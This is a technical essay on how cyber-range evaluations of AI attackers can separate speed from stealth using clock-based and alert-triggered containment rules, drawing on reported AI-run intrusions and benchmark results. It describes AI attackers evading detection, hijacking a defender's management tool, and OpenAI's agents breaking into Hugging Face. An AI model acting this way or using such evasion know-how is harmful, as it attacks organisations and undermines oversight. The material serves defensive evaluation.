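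On the military range, the attackers made almost no progress whether or not the defender detected them. Recorded detections came after 10 to 90 minutes. One attacker escaped detection and still took nothing. (This run brings the undetected total in the researchers' table to four, although their text counts three.) The researchers attribute the difference between the ranges to the networks. The military network was divided into sections that the attackers couldn't move between, while the enterprise network was fairly flat.

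The researchers describe the split as having no exceptions, with ten compromises on the enterprise range and ten successful defences or stalemates on the military one. The split was slightly less neat than that, because they scored the imitation of APT44 as a win for the attacker on the enterprise range and as a successful defence on the military one, although it took two machines on each. It took one of the two on the military range after the defender's session had ended.

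Like a pass under an alert-triggered rule, time to first detection is flawed as a measure of the attacker because it depends heavily on who is defending. One defender first detected the imitation of APT41 after 21 minutes, and the other never did. The attacker's speed also affects the score. The Opus 4.6 defender first noticed the imitation of APT29 in minute 121, and an attacker that finishes in 84 minutes would be done by then.

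The APT29 imitation was supposed to be the stealthiest of the five, since the real APT29 is known for long, quiet operations. On the enterprise range, it went unnoticed for longer than the more aggressive APT28 imitation against both defenders. But on the military range, Opus 4.6 detected the APT29 imitation after 35 minutes and the APT28 imitation after 90. None of the 20 attackers used the usual hiding methods that several of the real groups are known for. As in the earlier study, asking this model to be stealthy seems to have changed its behaviour very little.

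In 8 of the 10 enterprise experiments, the attackers did become hard to see in another way, by taking over the defender's own tool for managing machines, which made their commands look like normal administration. Nothing in their prompts suggested this, and they may have done it mainly because the tool was powerful and its factory password still worked. An alert-triggered rule would still reward them for stealth.

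The most useful thing a defender did in these experiments was to change the factory passwords on its security tools before the attack began. This helped the defenders more than faster detection did. Like the hardening of the small networks, it needed no alert, so the defender could choose when to do it.

### Whether the two abilities move separately

If speed and stealth always improved together, testers would have little need for two rules. Some evidence that they can come apart is in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which the security testing company compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rates were:

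| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* defines evasion as the ability to avoid detection by existing security and monitoring tools. GPT-6 Astra was barely better at it than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its success rate on long scenarios was more than twice as high. Only GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy.

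Comparing network attack with evasion is the least informative comparison in the table, though it is the one people are most likely to quote. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94% on network attack, so its successor could gain at most 6 points there. On evasion, the successor could have gained 49 points but gained one. The long scenarios are better evidence because neither model scored near the maximum.

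The evasion score is an average over very few tasks. The first three rows of the table cover 22 tasks in total, so about seven test evasion if the split is even. GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the 22, and both must be evasion tasks because it averaged 100% in the other two groups. With seven tasks, a 10-point improvement on one raises the average by about 1.4 points. The score could be flat because real gains on some tasks were offset by losses on others.

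None of these scores measures speed, and Irregular doesn't describe any defender that responds. The results suggest that a model can get much better at completing attacks without getting better at hiding them. They don't show that a model can get faster without getting stealthier, although a model that completes more attacks will also do better under many deadlines.

Tests give stronger evidence when detection has consequences. Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *ZERO-APT*, set four automated attackers against an AI defender on two Windows servers, in a contest played in rounds. If an AI judge decided that the defender had good evidence of an attack, the attacker lost whatever it had gained in that round. This resembles an alert-triggered rule, except that the attacker keeps its place in the network. The contest also had a limit of 8 to 12 rounds, depending on the scenario, which works like a clock-based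 rule.

Zheng and Zhu used three defenders of increasing strength and ran each attacker 100 times against each, which makes this a much larger experiment than the others:

| Attacker | Weak defender | Medium defender | Strong defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO-APT | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| Claude Code | 94% | 63% | 37% |
| PentestGPT | 70% | 41% | 12% |
| Aurora | 84% | 20% | 0% |

The weak defender noticed almost nothing, so the first column is close to a test without a defender. In that column, Claude Code and Aurora, a system that writes its whole attack plan in advance, are only 10 points apart, but the gap grows to 43 points against the medium defender. A test on an undefended range would have put Aurora ahead of PentestGPT, an order that reverses when a defender is detecting attacks.

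Aurora collapsed partly because the medium defender detected it far more often, in about 72% of the rounds that Zheng and Zhu scored, compared with 40% for PentestGPT and 32% for Claude Code. Aurora also couldn't change its plan after being detected, so each detection set it back more.

The top two attackers show the effect of recovery more clearly. The medium defender detected ZERO-APT and Claude Code at almost the same rate, 31% and 32%, yet ZERO-APT succeeded 14 percentage points more often. A tester who saw only the success rates might have attributed that gap to stealth. Both attackers ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.7. Zheng and Zhu credit their system's design, which checks that each step is possible and looks for another route when one fails. ZERO-APT also had better information, because after each round the judge explained to it what the defender had noticed, while Claude Code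 learned only whether it had succeeded. No real attacker gets such an explanation.

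## Which real defenders and attackers each rule represents

A containment rule models a defender. It represents a threat only indirectly, through the attackers it stops and the ones it lets through. A 60-minute deadline, for example, represents how long some organisation takes to act. Whether ransomware crews would beat that deadline depends on how fast they work, so calling it "the ransomware test" requires separate evidence about the crews.

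### Defenders who act by the clock

A deadline fits a defender who notices every intrusion at once but responds slowly. In the notation of the alert-triggered rule, A is close to zero, so the condition T < A + R becomes T < R, and the response delay R is the deadline.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, thinks slow response to a correct alert is the most common way defences fail. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 post on his MalwareTech blog, he writes that in many organisations an analyst confirms the alert, somebody declares an incident, and other departments discuss the response before anyone disconnects a machine. This can take days, and the security operations centre often has no authority to speed it up.

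A deadline can also represent a defender who acts on a schedule. The self-cleansing servers and restarting replicas described earlier rebuild whole machines, but companies can in effect apply a clock-based rule to a single account by giving it credentials that expire. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) advises companies to use temporary cloud credentials where they can and to change long-lived ones periodically.

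In the intrusion that Brucato and Clark investigated for the security company Sysdig, the attacker found working credentials in storage that anyone on the internet could read. If those credentials had lasted only an hour, they would very probably have expired before anybody found them. But an attacker who got a fresh one would still have had up to 60 minutes to use it, which is longer than the eight minutes this attacker needed.

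The third defender learns of the intrusion from somebody else. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* covers the break-ins that Google's incident-response business investigated in 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in 14%. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a free Early Warning service, which the government recommends to companies, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*.

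A deadline is a reasonable substitute for an outside warning, which doesn't depend on alerts in the victim's own network. The warning can still depend on what the attacker does. Police may learn of a break-in because stolen records have turned up for sale, so an attacker who sells nothing may never prompt a warning. For a defender who learns of break-ins this way, a deadline drawn at random from a wide range, probably extending to weeks, would be more realistic than a fixed one.

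### Defenders who act on alerts

The alert-triggered rule represents an organisation that monitors its machines, and the response delay, R, determines what sort of organisation. If EDR isolates machines automatically, R is a matter of seconds. Marcus Hutchins (MalwareTech) describes automatic isolation as a default feature of almost every EDR product. He recommends switching it on for alerts that ordinary work rarely causes, such as signs of credential theft, and locking the affected account at the same time. He argues that a company can always reconnect a machine but can't undo a ransomware attack.

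Responses take longer when people carry them out. The ten-minute delay in the example script would suit a SOC with analysts on duty who can isolate machines without asking. At the supercomputing centre in Illinois, which had a working SOC, the delay in November 2021 was almost three and a half hours.

Staff can also contain the wrong thing. MalwareTech describes teams reimaging the machine that raised the alert without realising the attacker has already used a stolen password to move to another. They may also leave that password working because changing it would disrupt whoever relies on it. The example script can't pick the wrong machine, so in that respect it represents a more competent defender than many real ones.

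### Fast criminals and patient spies

The clock most obviously represents criminals, who act quickly, and the alert trigger represents spies, who try to avoid detection. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings by the head of its consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), describes this difference in 2025, with criminal groups going for immediate impact and espionage groups trying to stay in the network for as long as possible.

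Breakout time, the usual measure of attacker speed, runs from the attacker's first access to its move onto a second machine. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes. It calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes the year before. The quickest breakout took 27 seconds.

In the five-machine network, breakout time would end when the attacker gets control of the admin workstation, before reaching the database server and the protected file, so it is not the same as T. A crew that breaks out in 29 minutes might finish within the hour or take two days, so its breakout time doesn't establish whether it would beat a 60-minute deadline. Breakout time does indicate how long a defender has before isolating a single machine is no longer enough. Breakout times also vary widely, and a few slow intrusions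 can raise the 29-minute average, so a typical crew may be faster.

Mandiant also reports that the median time between one criminal group getting into a network and a second group having access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now installs the second group's tools as it breaks in, and the second can use them whenever it likes, so the figure doesn't measure how soon the second group attacks.

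The change matters more for alert-triggered rules than for clocks. The initial infection often looks minor, and a script that waits for a high-severity alert would ignore it. Mandiant therefore advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. MalwareTech blames many slow responses on companies that alert on everything and overwhelm their analysts. The two positions are compatible if a company can pick out the routine alerts that precede serious attacks, but a company that raised the priority of every routine alert would probably respond more slowly to the one that mattered.

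For slow defenders, the standard measure is dwell time, how long an attacker has been in a network when the victim finds out. The median Mandiant reported rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and for espionage it was 122 days. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access to network equipment, lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered an intrusion that long, they would have lost the records of its first ten months. A real defender in that position couldn't tell when the attacker gained the foothold that starts the clock.

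Long dwell times are often evidence of stealth, but dwell time is an imperfect measure of it. In 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attacker. Dwell time in those cases ends when the attacker chooses to reveal the attack, so it is closer to T than to A. The figures also exclude intrusions that nobody has found yet, so they miss the quietest attackers.

A spy who stays in a network for 122 days may not have needed that long. One who copies the most valuable files on the first afternoon and stays for four months would beat an eight-hour deadline. Many spies want continuing access, and a range test that stops when the attacker copies one file doesn't measure that. FlipIt's scoring comes closer to measuring it, because it counts the share of time a player controls the resource.

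### Where the simple pairing fails

Ransomware crews have good reasons to be quiet. Many of their targets run EDR, and an automatic response could end the attack in its first few minutes. Mandiant reports that criminals as well as spies use the victim's own administrative tools to avoid detection. Some also target hypervisors, which run many virtual machines on one physical computer and which standard EDR often can't monitor. A crew that controlled the hypervisor could lock every server on that computer without triggering an alert from the EDR on those servers. The same crew would trigger many more alerts in a range where the designer had put a sensor on every system.

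Gaps in coverage also weaken scheduled rebuilding. According to Kutscher, BRICKSTORM runs on equipment that can't support ordinary security tools, and it routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up. A company that rebuilt its servers weekly would have done so 56 times in 393 days without removing an attacker from a network device left off the schedule.

Some state-linked attackers are fast. Several use ARTEX, an attack tool released in July 2026 that directs a group of AI agents. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX* (2026) describes a data-theft campaign that Microsoft links to China, with targets including software, semiconductor and telecommunications companies. The attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first stolen account to deep access, and in one case 15 minutes. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) cites CrowdStrike's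 finding that a Chinese group it calls Vapor Panda used the tool to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

An attacker with 140 targets can also risk being detected. @IT notes that endpoint protection stopped some ARTEX intrusions from spreading, but such a group loses little when it is shut out of one network among many. A spy who wants one particular network has far more reason to be careful. A range test with a single network and a single attempt represents the spy better than the group with many targets.

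The FBI's warning about ARTEX gives a different time, under three hours from initial targeting to privileged access. International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) notes that this describes the fastest cases, not the average. It doesn't contradict the 15 minutes because, as in a range, the time depends on when the clock starts. The FBI counts from when the attacker picks a target, while the 15 minutes are counted from the first stolen account.

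Some criminals are slow too. North Korean IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, largely to earn money for their government. Their median dwell time in Mandiant's data was 122 days, the same as for espionage. They get access by being hired, so a test that begins with a stolen foothold doesn't represent them under either rule.

The pairing also assumes that somebody acts on the alerts. In Mandiant's data, 44% of ransomware victims learned of the attack from the attacker, while 41% discovered it themselves. UA.News' *FBI* reports the bureau's view that ARTEX intrusions can set off security systems but move too quickly for specialists to respond easily. An organisation that receives alerts but does nothing until the ransom note arrives effectively has an unlimited R. An attacker could therefore fail the example alert-triggered test in the first 15 minutes and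 still do well against many real companies.

### AI-run intrusions

Most known intrusions by AI agents are fast and noisy. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that, according to Google's threat researchers, frameworks such as ARTEX leave traces that make them easier to catch. In one case, according to @IT, ARTEX generated 27 recorded events in 23 seconds while checking what an account could do. Few human attackers would work like that, so a rule that counts events could easily detect it. But @IT adds that a response triggered by an alert may come too late.

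This may change. In September 2026, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* reported that Google hadn't yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline in use. By November, Google had found one, exploit_agent, which compares software before and after a security update to work out which flaw the update fixed, then attacks websites that haven't installed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated autonomous attacks within three to six months and expects them to become stealthier.

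#### Eight minutes in a cloud account

The intrusion that Brucato and Clark describe took place on 28 November 2025. The attacker started with credentials it had found in public storage, and eight minutes later it ran the code that gave it administrator access. Brucato and Clark infer that it used language models throughout, because of the speed and style of its code and its references to accounts and software that don't exist.

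If the attacker's goal was administrator access, it would pass under the example alert-triggered rule even if a high-severity alert had fired in the first second, because it gained that access within the ten-minute response delay. The attacker was probably not stealthy, since it tried several roles it couldn't use, and Sysdig, which sells detection software, lists nearly a dozen of its own rules that match what the attacker did. An automatic response might well have stopped it.

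The case fits the example network badly in other ways. The attacker used 19 cloud identities, so revoking the first would have left it with 18. Its goal is also uncertain. It used the victim's AI services and rented an expensive machine suited to training models, then shut the machine down after five minutes. Brucato and Clark don't know whether it wanted to train a model or resell the computing power. T has no definite value when the attacker's goal is unknown, which is one reason range results are much tidier than incident reports.

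#### A weekend at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was slower. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. They entered those systems on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July.

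An attacker this active was very unlikely to avoid raising alerts. Even if only half of the 17,600 actions took place on Hugging Face's own systems, the agents would have needed to keep the risk of an alert below about 1 in 13,000 per action to have an even chance of raising none. The outcome therefore depended mostly on how the company recognised and handled the alerts it received.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted detection found the intrusion. Language models sorted the company's security data, and the connection between several signals revealed the attack. The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert, so A and R can't be separated. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that R had been longer at weekends. A scripted defender with the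 same ten-minute delay every day leaves out slower weekend responses, which real attackers can exploit.

Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Doing both prevents an attacker from keeping its progress after a reset. Willison, summarising OpenAI's account, writes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke certain credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. That was how OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible.

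#### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude Code. Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that they targeted about 30 organisations and breached several, and that by Anthropic's estimate AI did 80% to 90% of the work. That percentage measures how much human labour the attackers saved, not how long each break-in took or how many alerts it raised, so the campaign can't be classified as fast or quiet.

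How it came to light is more informative, because the warning came from the company that ran the model, which could see the attackers' requests. Such a company is a new kind of outside party, and attackers can avoid it by running a model themselves or choosing a provider that doesn't check. According to the FBI alert quoted by The Vanguard USA, Chinese models were the most common in the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, partly because they had no noticeable safeguards when the user described the work as security testing. For victims of those attackers, a deadline that represents an outside warning should probably be longer.

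### The dispute over "machine speed"

Security companies often conclude that only AI can respond quickly enough to AI. The Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* reports Google's view that defending against machine-speed threats at human speed isn't feasible, and describes the AI product that Google offers for the job. Hugging Face, which was a victim of an attack and doesn't mainly sell security, also credits AI with letting it keep pace. Its analysis agents reconstructed the attack in hours, work that would usually have taken days.

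Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech, argues that attacks at machine speed are not new and that stopping them doesn't take AI. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached nearly every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. Breakout times had been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Hutchins adds that language models are slow compared with ordinary programs.

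The history shows that automated attacks existed before language models. It is weaker evidence against the claim that AI changes the part of an intrusion people still do by hand, which is finding a way through a particular company's network. Hutchins accepts that vendors usually mean this, though he believes a simple script could find a way through most networks. He may be right, but a simple script would have been unlikely to succeed on Zero Energy, where the models had to form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools.

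Hutchins's evidence that AI attackers are weak and expensive is out of date. He cited Claude Mythos Preview's seven failures in ten attempts on an undefended network, at an estimated $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra was reliably solving Zero Energy for a median of $168 a run. Hutchins also wrote that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare, shortly before the FBI and Google described a series of them. Google also changed its position quickly. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* contrasts Google's November report with Mandiant's statement in March that breaches in 2025 were not the direct result of AI.

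The argument about defence has held up better, and it depends on the steps that make up R. Suppose an analyst takes 20 minutes to confirm an alert, a manager takes 30 to approve the response, and isolating the machine takes 5, so R is 55 minutes. An AI system that confirms the alert in one minute reduces R to 36, which is still longer than the average breakout time of 29 minutes. Letting the EDR isolate the machine without approval removes nearly all of the delay and doesn't require a language model.

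Hugging Face's experience supports both sides. AI found the intrusion, which counts against Hutchins, but one of the company's main remedies was to make sure alerts reach a person promptly. The company's AI analysis was also unexpectedly delayed. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the attack records because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so the company had to switch to an open-weight model on its own computers.

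Hutchins would prefer companies not to depend on a fast response. If attackers can't extract a password from a machine, defenders don't have to react quickly when they try. The experiments with imitated hacking groups support this view, since changing factory passwords beforehand helped the defenders more than detecting the attacker sooner. Neither containment rule represents this preventive work, because it happens before the clock starts or an alert fires.

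### What the NCSC concluded from Zero Energy

The NCSC cautions that Zero Energy doesn't show a model could evade a capable security operations team, but that is only one kind of defender. The range had no containment deadline, and alerts never triggered containment, which is closer to how some real companies operate.

Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks without help. He based this on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The two statements are consistent because they concern different defenders. A company where nobody acts on alerts overnight is more like Zero Energy than like a company with a capable SOC.

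Dwell times give a rough idea of how much this matters. If victims discovered intrusions at a constant rate, with a median of 14 days, the chance of discovering one within any given time would be

```
1 − 2^(−time / 14 days)
```

For GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours, this comes to about 3%. The true figure is probably higher, because real discovery times vary more than this assumption allows, and because many intruders in Mandiant's data were people taking care to hide, while a noisy model might be discovered much sooner. Still, a script that isolates the laptop ten minutes after the first high-severity alert represents a much better defender than the typical victim in Mandiant's data.

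Haigh expects open-weight models with similar abilities to appear during 2027, which would let more attackers work without a provider watching them. His advice includes fixing known flaws within hours, monitoring continuously, and being able to isolate and recover machines while essential services keep running.

For each version of the rules, the table lists the defender it represents, the attackers it distinguishes, and the attackers it misses because they pass easily or fall outside the test.

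| Rule | Defender modelled | Attackers it tells apart | Attackers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deadline of minutes or hours | Notices every intrusion but takes a fixed time to act | Those who finish quickly and those who need longer | Noisy attackers who finish in time |
| Single deadline of days or weeks | Waits for a warning from outside | Those who finish before the warning and those who need longer | Nearly all fast criminals, and spies who take what they want early |
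| Repeated resets | Rebuilds machines or replaces credentials on a schedule | Those who can work in short stages and those who need unbroken access | Attackers on equipment outside the schedule, or with credentials that stay valid |
| Alert trigger with a delay of seconds | Lets EDR isolate machines automatically | Those who set off the chosen alerts and those who don't | Attackers on systems without EDR, and workers hired under false identities |
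| Alert trigger with a delay of minutes or hours | Has a SOC that must confirm the alert and approve the response | Quiet or quick attackers and those who are both noisy and slow | Noisy attackers who finish within the delay, as in the Sysdig case |
| Alerts with no containment | Collects alerts but doesn't act on them | Only those who can reach the goal and those who can't | Every capable attacker, however slow or noisy |

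## Designing and reporting a test that separates speed from stealth

A test can separate speed from stealth by running the same attacker on the same network under four conditions: no defender, a clock-based rule, an alert-triggered rule, and both rules, with containment as soon as either is met. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared networks with and without a defender. That comparison shows how much the defender achieved, but not whether the attacker failed because it was slow or noisy.

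### Running the four conditions

Each run should start from the same saved copy of the network, with old alerts cleared. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) did roughly this on a range of 37 virtual machines. They restored the network before every run, let it settle for half an hour, and chose the next defender at random. Random order matters with commercial EDR because a product update during the test could otherwise affect one condition more than another.

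The EDR should keep the same settings in all four conditions, including the one with no scripted defender. The tester can then record when each undefended run finishes and when it first triggers an alert, and use these times to predict how often the attacker would pass under each rule. If the actual pass rate differs from the prediction by more than chance would explain, the rule probably changed how the attacker behaved.

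Two invented attackers show how to read the results. Both always reach the goal if nobody interferes. The fast, noisy attacker takes 30 minutes in 80% of its runs and 90 minutes in the rest, and raises three high-severity alerts an hour on average. The slow, quiet attacker takes 50 minutes in 20% of its runs and three hours in the rest, and raises one such alert every ten hours. The deadline is 60 minutes, the response delay is 10 minutes, and the first containment ends the run. If alerts arrive at random, the formulas for the two rules give these pass rates:

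| Condition | Fast, noisy attacker | Slow, quiet attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 100% | 100% |
| Clock only | 80% | 20% |
| Alert only | 30% | 79% |
| Both | 29% | 19% |

The ranking reverses between the two rules. A laboratory that ran only the clock condition would report that the fast attacker succeeds four times as often, while one that ran only the alert condition would put the quiet attacker far ahead. Comparing the conditions in pairs shows why:

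| Comparison | Fast attacker loses | Quiet attacker loses | Runs that account for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defender to clock | 20 points | 80 points | Those that needed more than 60 minutes |
| No defender to alert | 70 points | 21 points | Those in which an alert led to containment before the attacker finished |
| Clock to both | 51 points | 1 point | Those that beat the deadline but not the alerts |
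| Alert to both | Under 1 point | 60 points | Those that beat the alerts but not the deadline |

The drop in pass rate from the clock condition to the combined condition is the best indicator of stealth, because it excludes attacks longer than an hour. Among runs that finish within the hour, the fast attacker passes 37% when alerts also count, and the quiet attacker passes 94%. The quiet attacker's runs in this group take longer (50 minutes, compared with 30), so its advantage can't come from finishing sooner.

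Comparing the clock condition directly with the alert condition is much less useful, because which one is harder for the attacker depends on the deadline and response delay the tester chose.

The alert condition can't distinguish a quiet attacker from a quick one by itself. Suppose one attacker takes 20 minutes and raises three alerts an hour, and another takes 5 hours 10 minutes and raises one every ten hours. With a ten-minute response delay, both pass 61% of the time, although the first raises alerts 30 times as often. Measuring their completion times without a defender would distinguish them.

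### Copying containment times from another run

The four conditions leave one difference between the rules uncontrolled, which is whether the attacker's own behaviour sets the time of containment. Experimental psychologists handle a similar problem with a yoked control, in which one subject receives the same events that another subject's behaviour produced.

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes an early version that Seligman and Maier used on dogs in the 1960s. One group could end each electric shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was yoked to a dog in the first, so its shocks began and ended at the same moments whatever it did. A third group received no shocks. Only the yoked dogs later failed to learn how to escape a shock. Since the first two groups had received identical shocks, the experimenters could attribute the difference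 between them to the yoked dogs' lack of control.

No AI intrusion test appears to have used a yoked control, so this design is a proposal. If an alert leads to containment at minute 37 of one run, a script would trigger containment of a fresh copy of the same model at minute 37 of a matched run, regardless of what that copy had done. The two runs would differ only in whether the attacker's own behaviour set the timing. The undefended runs would correspond to the dogs that received no shocks.

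If the pass rates in the two sets of runs are about equal, the timing of the attacker's alerts probably has little to do with its progress. The rates would differ for an attacker that saves its noisy actions for the end. Suppose the fast attacker raised alerts only in the last ten minutes of each attack. It would pass every alert run, because containment would always come too late. In the matched clock runs, it would fail whenever a 90-minute attack was given the containment time of a 30-minute one. This happens in 16% of pairs, so its pass rate would be 84%.

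A gap doesn't prove that the attacker planned its timing. Some runs may go badly, making the attacker both slow and noisy, and the matched runs break this link between slowness and noise by pairing good runs with bad ones. Critics of yoked controls in psychology have similarly objected that ordinary variation between subjects can produce a systematic difference between the groups.

*Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* describes the method's use outside animal research, in studies of learning games. One player gets help suited to their needs, and a matched player gets the same help, which may happen to suit the second player too. Similarly, a copied containment time may happen to fall just after the second attacker finishes, so a test needs more than a handful of pairs.

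To separate speed from stealth, the tester can go further and swap containment times between two different attackers. With the invented attackers, the pass rates would be:

| Attacker | Contained at the fast attacker's times | Contained at the quiet attacker's times |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, noisy | 30% | 95% |
| Slow, quiet | 3% | 79% |

Both attackers face the same containment times within each column, so the fast attacker's lead comes from its speed. Each row shows a single attacker, so the higher pass rate in the right column comes from the quiet attacker's later alerts. Together, the comparisons show that one attacker is faster and the other is stealthier, and neither rule alone could establish both.

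An alert run that finishes without an alert has no containment time to copy to the matched run. If the matched run then has unlimited time, slow attackers will look better than they should. The tester could instead give every attacker several goals, score only the first, and keep recording alerts while the attacker works on the others.

### Choosing the deadline, the threshold and the delay

The settings should match the kind of defender the tester wants to represent. A tester can base the deadline on how long attackers kept their access before containment in a company's past incidents, but that deadline is probably too short because the records leave out intrusions that nobody found.

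Another approach is to base the time limit on how long the attacker needs. Nyberg and colleagues made each run two hours long because their automated attacker needed about that long to reach its goals on the undefended network. A limit chosen this way is likely to distinguish between attackers, but it doesn't reflect how quickly any particular company contains an attack. A tester can combine the approaches by taking one deadline from company records and adding a few on either side of the median time attackers need on the undefended network.

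To set the alert threshold, the tester can replay a month of a real company's alerts through the script and count how many machines it would have isolated. If the company would accept 5 isolations a day and the script makes 400, the threshold is too low. The tester would miss this problem if they set the threshold on a range with no ordinary users.

The response delay should come from a SOC's own records of when each alert arrived and when somebody acted on it, including at night and at weekends. Using the average delay can be misleading. Suppose a SOC acts within 10 minutes on 70% of alerts but takes eight hours over the other 30%, which arrive overnight. The average is about two and a half hours, and the fast attacker always finishes sooner than that, so it would pass every run against a script that used the average. If the script drew its delays from the real pattern, the attacker would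 pass only 51% of runs.

No single value will suit every organisation, so testers should report how the pass rate changes over several. For the invented attackers under the alert-triggered rule, the results would be:

| Response delay | Fast, noisy attacker | Slow, quiet attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 78% |
| 10 minutes | 30% | 79% |
| 30 minutes | 81% | 82% |
| 90 minutes | 100% | 89% |

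The ranking changes here even though the rule stays the same. A tester who reported only the 30-minute result would conclude that the attackers were about equally good, and one who reported only the 90-minute result might call the noisy attacker stealthier.

### How many runs to make

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy look conclusive, but a model that sometimes fails could produce the same result. The lower end of a standard 95% interval is the success rate, p, at which 12 successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

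```
p^12 = 0.025
p = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74
```

The result is compatible with a model that fails about a quarter of the time. Raising the lower bound on the success rate to 90% would take about 35 successes in a row.

Many evaluators would instead calculate an error bar that assumes a large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this error bar shrinks to zero when every run succeeds, which wrongly implies certainty. They consider the calculation above too cautious and recommend either the Wilson interval, which gives a lower bound of 76% for 12 out of 12, or a simple Bayesian interval, which gives 75%. The choice among these three matters little here, but the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the data, can do much worse. In simulations with 15 pass-or-fail results in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*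 (2026), 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only 69% of the time, compared with about 96% for Wilson intervals.

Comparing attackers often takes far more runs. About a dozen runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference between 30% and 79%, but telling 80% from 90% takes about 200 of each. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, 200 runs under each of four conditions would cost about $134,000 for one model, though containment would end some of them early. A tester with less money would do better to look for large differences than to rank closely matched attackers.

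Adding conditions also leaves fewer runs for each combination. Nyberg and colleagues' 134 runs covered four defenders and two kinds of attacker, with and without simulated users, which leaves about eight runs per combination. The researchers also removed machines at random from some runs.

Repeating a test on one network doesn't show how the attacker would do on another. Ten runs on each of three networks are not 30 independent results, because runs on the same network tend to succeed or fail together. Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable for small samples grouped like this. They also recommend analysing matched results as pairs, which would apply to runs that share a containment time.

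### Time, tokens and parallel agents

The tester also has to decide how many tokens the attacker can use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 20 million would have concluded that none of the models could complete it.

Other evidence from 2026 also shows that models do better with larger token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised success by roughly the same number of percentage points, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The Decoder reports a similar result from Lyptus Research, which measures how long the hardest tasks a model can manage would take a person. For GPT-5.3 Codex, that time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the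 budget rose from 2 million tokens to 10 million. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, three of the five models examined on The Last Ones were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so even that budget may be too small.

A token limit can act as a hidden deadline. If an attacker uses 20 million tokens an hour, a limit of 10 million stops it after 30 minutes, and a 60-minute containment deadline never takes effect. The result would look like a failure to finish before the deadline, even if the attacker would have finished in 45 minutes with more tokens. The log should therefore record whether the deadline, an alert or the token limit ended each run.

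Running more agents helps the attacker under the clock-based rule but hurts it under the alert-triggered rule. If ten copies of the fast, noisy attacker work separately through the same laptop, at least one will almost certainly finish within the 60-minute deadline. But together they raise 30 alerts an hour, so under the alert-triggered rule they almost always lose the laptop before any copy finishes, whereas a single copy passes 30% of the time.

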